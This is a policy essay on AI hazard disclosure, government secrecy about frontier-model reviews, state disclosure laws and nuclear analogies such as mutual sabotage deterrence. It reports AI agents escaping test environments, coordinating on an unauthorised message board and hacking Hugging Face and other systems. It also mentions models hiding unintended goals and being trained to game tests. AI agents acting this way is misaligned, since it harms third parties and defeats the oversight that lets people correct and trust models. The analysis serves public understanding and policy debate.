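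Several proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted release. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right points, but not after a developer has published the weights. Controls on chips may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a company from publishing one it has already trained. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban but calls for developers of open models to meet the same safety duties as everyone else. A voluntary White House review of frontier models reportedly excludes open ones.

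The First Amendment may limit what the government can require. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The *Progressive* case offers little guidance because it left the constitutional question open for nuclear designs.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, proposes the most detailed compromise. It reports that developers who want an open model increasingly start with a Chinese one, even though tests have found such models much easier to manipulate than American ones. It attributes this to irregular American releases, which leave developers unable to plan. American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation, yet want Congress to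 exempt them from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft. The institute would grant the exemption to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks.

A schedule like this would do least harm if it covered only models no more dangerous than the Chinese ones anyone can already download. Publishing such models would add little to what attackers have, and would give American users an alternative to the Chinese ones. The same reasoning does not justify publishing the strongest models, which can do things that no open model can. The reasoning also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish. If Beijing's controls lead them to stop, adversaries will find fewer substitutes for American models, and American companies will gain more time by withholding theirs.

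## What the public is told about AI risks, 2025–2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's new model Mythos was announced as a serious danger to computer security. According to the Center for American Progress (2026), a research institute in Washington, the announcement led to an executive order in June and a set of rules in August that the White House declined to publish. The order and the rules concern hazard information, in this case what the models can do and how they go wrong.

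### Executive Order 14409

The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, leads this work. After consulting other officials, its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything. The tests cover only hacking, not biological weapons or models that resist human control.

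The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft, which the president refused to sign, had called for 90 days, according to a comment quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum.

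The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers still cannot opt out of the NSA's tests. That is probably true of models on sale, because the NSA can buy access to them, but the order gives the agency no power to demand unreleased ones.

Companies had other reasons to cooperate. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued to obtain the framework, states in its *Complaint* (2026) that the shutdown happened within ninety minutes, and that Mythos 5 returned at first only for partners the government had chosen. A company that had watched this might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats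 the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the framework was not classified. An official told reporters that the administration would not broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

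On 4 August officials went through the text with selected companies. People briefed on the meetings described some of it to reporters, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The text covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

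The official text had still not appeared by early November. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Within two weeks the government had handed over 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found under a narrower request. According to the government's index, reported in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), these include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

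The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice as grounds for withholding the framework. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what officials told reporters in August. They may have classified the framework later, or only parts of it.

### How strong is the case for secrecy?

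Secrecy is easiest to defend for the tests themselves. Hackers could learn from a published test which techniques the NSA knows about, and a developer could train a model to score well or badly on it. There is also a case for hiding the partners' names, since a thief who wanted an unreleased hacking tool could look for the partner with the weakest defences. The government instead said that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

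The case for hiding the rules is much weaker. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports two defences of the secrecy, that national security requires it and that the document is still evolving. The government could deal with the second by publishing each new version. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, told the same outlet, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Secrecy could also make the programme less effective. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer for a review they know little about.

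According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), those companies were mostly smaller developers and makers of open models. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, partly because large companies could prepare for rules that their competitors had never seen.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would do this (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Atomic scientists made a similar demand in 1945 and won a civilian commission, but the law that created it also made secrecy permanent. Moving reviews of frontier AI to a civilian agency would therefore not be enough to make them public.

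The Federation of American Scientists, which came out of that movement, objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. In the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. She proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres take no money from AI developers, but they depend on the agencies whose work they would check. They would also check it in secret, so the public would learn nothing new except the criteria for partners.

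None of these proposals would make public the test results, which are the most useful information about the hazards. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published measurements of how well open and closed models could hack. So a government can evidently report what models can do without revealing every detail of how it tests them.

### What companies must publish

American AI companies' duties to inform the public come mainly from state law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

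| Rule | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The text of the order | Test results, and early access to models from companies that agree |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

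Each company writes its own framework, so a cautious company may promise more than a careless one. But California law allows the state to fine a large developer that breaks its published promises, and it protects employees who report dangers. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first state requirement of this kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

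The public learns much less about incidents. California will publish only anonymous summaries, once a year from 2027. It also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report an agent that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody.

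### Agents that escaped their test environments

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one such incident, and OpenAI published a good deal about it. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on 26 August that reconstructed the attack, explained why the safeguards had failed and announced changes, including restricted internet access and closer monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. From about 1,300 transcripts, they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

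Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to a video report in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed was the fourth of its kind.

Protect Democracy uses OpenAI's report to argue that the field learns from prompt disclosure and that government secrecy gets in the way. Outside researchers working on the problem cannot find out whether the federal review tests for models hacking without being told to. The order gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the order covers how well a model can hack but not this behavior.

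These reports are weaker evidence that companies can be trusted to disclose incidents voluntarily. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and had thousands of records of what the agents did, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. The Castle Bravo accident became public in much the same way, after fallout sickened the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, there is no outside victim to report it, and the public cannot know how often this happens.

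Disclosing an incident can also hurt the company. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Investigating serious incidents is reasonable, but it could discourage other companies from disclosing theirs unless regulators punish concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

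### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worries about secrets that companies would keep before any accident. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and he thinks companies could well build it before 2030. He estimated that the public typically hears of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists.

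He expects a company with AGI to keep it secret for longer, while using it to build still more powerful systems. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown. A few dozen people would judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. Groups that small could easily fail to notice if the AI had unintended goals and hid them. Even if they made it obedient, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

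Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe that they were already racing nearly as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out regardless of what the American public was told. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, when Stalin knew about the bomb even though it was kept secret from Congress.

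He wants companies to promise not to train AGI in secret, and to publish their best internal test scores once their models pass a set level. He does not want them to publish the weights. They would also publish a safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is not endangering the public) and let employees criticise it freely. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to any model the company was still using internally. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the models. He concedes that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident about the specific measures.

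The weakest step in the argument is the claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can. A government that has not yet fully committed may do so once it hears that AGI exists, as the American government did after a committee told it that a bomb might be feasible. Voters who hear the news may also demand that their country win. When Americans learned about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, they pushed Truman towards building it. Kokotajlo could answer that spies would tell a rival government anyway, but that would not put public pressure on it.

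The proposed access would also make distillation easier. With ten thousand accounts, a company would struggle to spot one researcher who was copying the model for a rival. Publishing the test scores and the safety case would not create this problem, but it would do less to find hidden faults, since readers could question the company's reasoning without being able to examine the model.

Nuclear history only partly supports Kokotajlo's argument about small groups. He mentions that Manhattan Project physicists feared the first test might ignite the atmosphere, then did the calculations and decided it was safe. They were right, but they could calculate from established physical laws. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will acquire in training. AI developers therefore cannot check their conclusions in the same way, which makes outside scrutiny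 more valuable.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Others would instead make AI research itself secret. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* proposes this and calls the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent. According to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, officials were already considering the idea in 2024. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that December that members of the Biden administration had warned him against funding AI start-ups. By his account, they said the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

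Former Biden officials dispute this, and the public evidence is mainly the recollections of people with a stake in the argument. In July 2024 the Commerce Department publicly advised against restricting open-weight models for now, which suggests that secrecy was not settled policy. An official may still have said something of the kind in a meeting.

The history in Andreessen's story is exaggerated. The government classified bomb design, uranium enrichment and, for a time, much of laser fusion, but university physicists continued to publish research on the nucleus. Isolating the dangerous part of AI mathematics would be even harder, because the same methods are used to translate text and study proteins.

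A law that made private AI research secret from the start would also face a First Amendment challenge, and the *Progressive* case did not settle whether even the rule for Restricted Data is constitutional. Disputes over encryption may be a closer precedent. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling left room for the government to restrict code, and model weights are harder to describe as an exchange of ideas because nobody can read them. An agency would probably also need clear authority from Congress to impose such a system on an industry this large.

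The government can obtain secrecy much more easily by agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review before publication. Officials could ask AI researchers to sign similar contracts in return for government money, computing power or access to classified tests. Executive Order 14409 already provides for nondisclosure requirements during the 30-day reviews. Such agreements raise fewer constitutional problems, but they could keep the people who build the safeguards from discussing them. The commentator quoted on LessWrong pointed out that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance and so could not read classified rules about their own models. Chernobyl's operators likewise worked under instructions that left out the reason for a vital rule.

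### What has public knowledge changed?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

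Readers can check METR's account of what 1,200 agents did against the evidence, but to accept these warnings they have to trust an insider's judgement of the risk of extinction. Insiders may know things that others do not, and those who resign usually give up money to speak, but their estimates may still be wrong.

Polls around that time found widespread concern about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), published on 8 October, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

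The two figures do not show that the resignations changed anyone's mind. To measure a change, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after September. Even then, with 1,000 people in each poll, a difference of less than about four points could be due to chance. The answers may also reflect the recent news about AI agents hacking other companies, or many people's worries about jobs and electricity bills.

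In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes candidates in both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the effect of data centres on utility bills, which are closer to daily life than extinction or hacking. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly, but this is weak evidence about voters, because such groups choose which candidates to support and may pick likely winners. The Democrats' win is also weak evidence, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

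The September warnings cannot have caused the state disclosure laws, because California and New York passed theirs in 2025 and Illinois followed in July 2026. The most plausible case of hazard information changing policy is the April announcement about Mythos, which led to a presidential order within two months. But Anthropic could have briefed officials privately, so the order might have followed without a public announcement.

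Strong AI legislation is much more likely after the election, according to Transformer, although it would still need Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Members of Congress could then demand the seven-page framework, whatever the court decides about Protect Democracy's request.

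## Where the comparison between nuclear technology and AI holds and where it fails

American officials often describe AI in nuclear terms. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Nuclear history's usefulness as a guide to what people should publish about AI depends on whether AI shares the features that decided the nuclear cases.

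| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI models | What follows for openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Every bomb needs fissile material | Training needs a great many chips, running a model far fewer | Published knowledge is less safe than it was with bombs |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs new material and factory work | Copying the weights costs almost nothing | Strong reason to withhold dangerous weights, but not facts about them |
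| Tacit knowledge | Slows newcomers who have the documents | Needed to train a model, hardly at all to use one | Training methods are safer to publish than weights |
| Explanation and recipe | Usually easy to separate | Easy for test scores, hard for examples of misuse | Publish the scores and hold back some examples |
| Who holds the secrets | Mostly governments | Mostly companies | Disclosure laws matter more than declassification |
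| Civilian uses | Few | Very many | Secrecy costs more, and more people need warnings |
| A shared demonstration | Hiroshima | Nothing on that scale | People depend more on published measurements |

### Chips and fissile material

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think nuclear technology and AI are more different than alike, but they accept that both need a scarce physical input. Few states could enrich uranium or separate plutonium on an industrial scale, and few organisations have the computing power to train a leading model. The United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

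*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that chips are not the equivalent of plutonium. It describes the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it.

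Hatz cites two more differences identified in a study of computing power by Sastry and colleagues. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and nothing in nuclear history closely resembles the release of a trained model's weights. Another difference is that a country with less than a critical mass of uranium cannot build a bomb, whereas a developer with half the chips can train for longer or settle for a weaker model.

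Nuclear experts could explain a great deal because their readers still had no plutonium. The need for chips provides some of the same protection for AI, because a reader who learns how a company trained a frontier model may be unable to afford to repeat the training. It provides much less once the weights are public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, while developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands. Published methods that reduce the computing power a model needs fall somewhere between these two cases. A method that halves it is worth about as much to a rival as twice the chips. The centrifuge similarly made enriched uranium cheaper for countries that could build one. A government that relies on chip controls should therefore worry more about such methods than about reports of what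 a model can do.

### Copies and skills

A country that helps another build a bomb has to send reactors, centrifuges or experts across borders, and intelligence agencies may notice. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with an openly released AI model, which nobody can contain. Gibbons quotes an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that objects to the whole analogy on similar grounds. It argues that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to publicly releasing "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

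The comparison fails for model weights. Readers of the Smyth Report, Morland's article and Khan's stolen drawings still had to build the hardware, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights has a working model and, unlike a thief with a stolen bomb, can improve it with further training. So the modest harm that nuclear publications seem to have done doesn't justify releasing the weights of a dangerous model. This objection doesn't apply to facts about a model, which a company can publish while withholding the weights.

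Withholding the weights does not guarantee that they stay secret, either. Wildeford and Delaney judge in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

Tacit knowledge protects training methods better than weights, because someone who reads a description of a training run still has to make it work. This protection may not last. AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If they can replace an experienced engineer, companies that publish their methods can no longer assume that readers lack the skill to use them. Iraq, by contrast, had to employ thousands of scientists and still had no finished bomb after a decade.

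### Separating explanation from recipe

A physicist can describe a bomb's blast and fallout without giving away the design. AI testers can similarly publish a model's scores, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for hacking. But AI has no separate dangerous part to leave out. As Klyman and Piliero point out, the same system that helps scientists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. To prove that a model gives such help, a tester has to get useful answers from it, and publishing those answers would show readers how to make the weapon. Publishing the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards would let others get the same answers.

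Testers can avoid this by publishing the score and the type of task, and sending the working examples only to the developer. Readers then have to trust the tester, as newspaper readers had to trust Bethe about the Princeton student's bomb. Letting independent auditors see the examples would partly solve this problem.

AI experts also know less about what they are explaining than nuclear physicists did. By August 1945, physicists could say fairly accurately what another bomb would do. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI as imprecise and often wrong, so a published score should come with an explanation of how the testers got it and how far off it could be.

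### Companies in place of governments

In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the secrets. Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that AI's main developers, investments and intellectual property are private. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Declassification would reveal little about this private work, and freedom of information requests cover only records that officials hold. A company can publish an embarrassing report without official permission, but it can also withhold information without having to justify classifying it. Laws that require disclosure therefore matter more for AI than they did for the bomb.

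Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic can decide to release models that might harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through people who misuse them. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with threats from advanced AI.

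Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the same worry to argue for a government project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the country cannot have "random CEOs" with the nuclear button, and that start-ups could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies. An article in Lawfare argues that the Apollo moon programme is a better model than the Manhattan Project. Each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, but the Manhattan Project was secret and had a single purpose, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology had many uses, as AI does.

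A government project could add official classification to existing commercial secrecy and make it harder for employees to speak out. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it starts to escape human control. By contrast, the Chicago scientists who wrote the Franck Report in 1945 could legally warn only the government.

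### How many people use it

Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry, and even armed forces will probably use it mostly for tasks such as supporting decisions. Horowitz and Kahn would rather govern AI through standards bodies and regulators like those for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. They think work on an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency takes time away from that approach.

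Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are not as sharply divided as Klyman and Piliero suggest. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosive in a reactor it had promised to use peacefully, and the same centrifuge plant can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. But the two uses are even harder to separate in AI, so secrecy about AI research would obstruct far more harmless work.

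Because AI has general uses, more people also need information about its hazards. Few people ever choose a reactor, but any hospital or school may have to choose an AI model and needs to know its faults. Drug regulators already require similar information, on labels that list a drug's side effects without explaining how to make it.

Horowitz and Kahn are less convincing about misuse. They say it is uncertain whether AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They add that training more physicists would also make such weapons easier to get, yet nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons. But training a physicist takes years, and a physicist's expertise can't be copied like software. They also wrote in June 2025, before the attacks of 2026 showed that AI can do serious damage by hacking, though not that it can help a novice build a bomb.

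### Without a Hiroshima

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and several studies in Hatz's review note that no similar agreement exists about the risks of AI. But the bombings were not enough to make the great powers agree on international control the following year. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb.

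Hiroshima provided evidence of the bomb's power that people could inspect. When de Seversky claimed in 1946 that this power was exaggerated, senators could question officers who had surveyed the ruins. In the last week of July 2026, the head of Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests, while the head of Meta presented widely available superintelligence as a protection against concentrated power. Voters deciding which of them is right have no comparable evidence to examine, because an AI catastrophe has not happened.

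AI may never cause a single event like Hiroshima. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI's dangers to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, because in both cases damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. It gives disinformation and political polarisation as examples already under way. If AI's harms are mostly of this kind, fallout is a better precedent than Hiroshima for explaining them to the public. People could not see the strontium-90 in fallout, but they learned about it from measurements that scientists outside the government published year after year. Regular independent tests of AI models could inform the public about AI's harms in the same way.

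### Is a poor likeness still useful?

Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still worth making. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, help people describe AI competition and notice where it differs from the Cold War. Nuclear history also offers warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, which is a reason to doubt that rivals will accept rules that preserve one country's lead. People can also learn from discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, as in the many criticisms of an atomic energy agency for AI.

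Nuclear history can also widen the range of policies that people take seriously. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a plan that O'Keefe modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that did not join.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the analogy is useless, but a weaker one to Horowitz and Kahn, who worry that the analogy gives governments false hope of controlling the spread of models. Her review also left out studies that made no recommendations, and this probably favoured authors who found the comparison helpful.

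The failures of nuclear controls are usually a better guide to AI policy than the successes. Secrecy failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union even though the Army could isolate its scientists in the desert, so there is reason to doubt that secrecy will work for AI companies, which have far less control over their staff. Controls on fissile material have succeeded, but that is weaker evidence that controls on chips will, because chips are easier to replace and harder to find.

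Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting a successful agreement, the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres rather than the ships themselves. An AI version could require governments to notify one another of dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. Such notices would give information about hazards, like those that countries promised after Chernobyl.

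### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old bomb changes that country's position in the world, while AI's value increases gradually with performance. If so, AI has even less of a single secret to protect than the bomb had. They allow that superintelligence is a possible exception, since it might give its first owner a lasting advantage.

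Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from that possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which if one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

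The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why this does not carry over directly to AI. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to exceed 910 to justify a strike with a 10 percent chance of success. With a 90 percent chance, a prize of just over 12 is enough. Weapons that can survive an attack keep π low, so both sides can safely wait.

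In the model, the loser of a race to AGI could not strike back because the winner would dominate it completely. If the winner lost control of its AI, the loser would share the disaster. Waiting would therefore be dangerous, and MAIM is meant to make it safer by letting a state stop its rival before either happens.

That assumption is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country that fell behind might steal the leader's model. In either case, losing the race would be less disastrous, and countries would have less reason to sabotage a rival. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

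*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, describes how the threats would work. States would tell one another which activities they considered intolerable, above all a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. They would respond to a dangerous project with interference that escalated from cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are vulnerable because their data centres are huge and hot, their security is lax and the supply of chips is easy to disrupt. States would also avoid protecting their own projects in ways that rivals might see as preparation to dominate them.

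### What each side would have to see

Deterrence of this kind requires a state to know how many chips its rival has, where they are, whether they are being used to serve ordinary customers or to design a new AI, and what the rival's scientists are working on. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that either Washington or Beijing could find all this out.

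Chips and data centres are visible, but governments can misread their purpose. A Chinese stockpile of chips might be for a national cloud computing service, and an American government that misunderstood this could attack for no reason. A better algorithm might go unnoticed until it is too late. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which was built relatively cheaply and surprised senior American officials. AI could also progress faster than spies can report, and the work is spread across at least a dozen American laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods.

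American analysts disproved the missile gap by counting Soviet launchers in satellite photographs, but such photographs cannot show algorithms. Misjudging a rival's AI progress under MAIM could also be worse than an unnecessary arms build-up, because it could lead to an attack.

More openness between governments would reduce this danger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using technology to confirm where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. Hatz cites a study by Baker, who considers the problem manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and experts develop the methods in advance. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also recommends doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes exchanges between verification experts. Published research also helps. When Chinese companies release open-weight models, American analysts can examine the models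 directly.

The threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to conceal their progress. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued enrichment in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They hope fear of attack will instead persuade states to accept inspections, but this is plausible only if states believe passing an inspection will protect them.

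### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who launched it, but AI development advances in small steps, so a rival may never find the moment to act. Rendall and colleagues note that many people expect AGI within a decade and a few think it already exists, so a threat to attack "when AGI arrives" would mean little. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that an attack on American AI could start a nuclear war, since a 2018 policy review warned that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

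Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than retaliating for an attack. They argue that vague limits can deter, as they do for cyberattacks on the American power grid. They also expect that AIs improving themselves would need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They say MAIM can work even if a state does not know who sabotaged it. Anonymous sabotage may do just as much damage, but they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and a state could easily misread an anonymous warning.

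A harder objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that abandons its AI project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose that winning is worth V, the project costs I and rivals will stop it with probability q. The attempt is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × V > I

If winning an AI race is worth a hundred times the cost of trying, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to deter the attempt. In nuclear deterrence, retaliation a hundred times as large as the gain from attacking could deter an attacker who thought retaliation only slightly more than 1 percent likely. The 99 percent figure leaves out the chance that sabotage leads to war, which would make trying to win the race less attractive.

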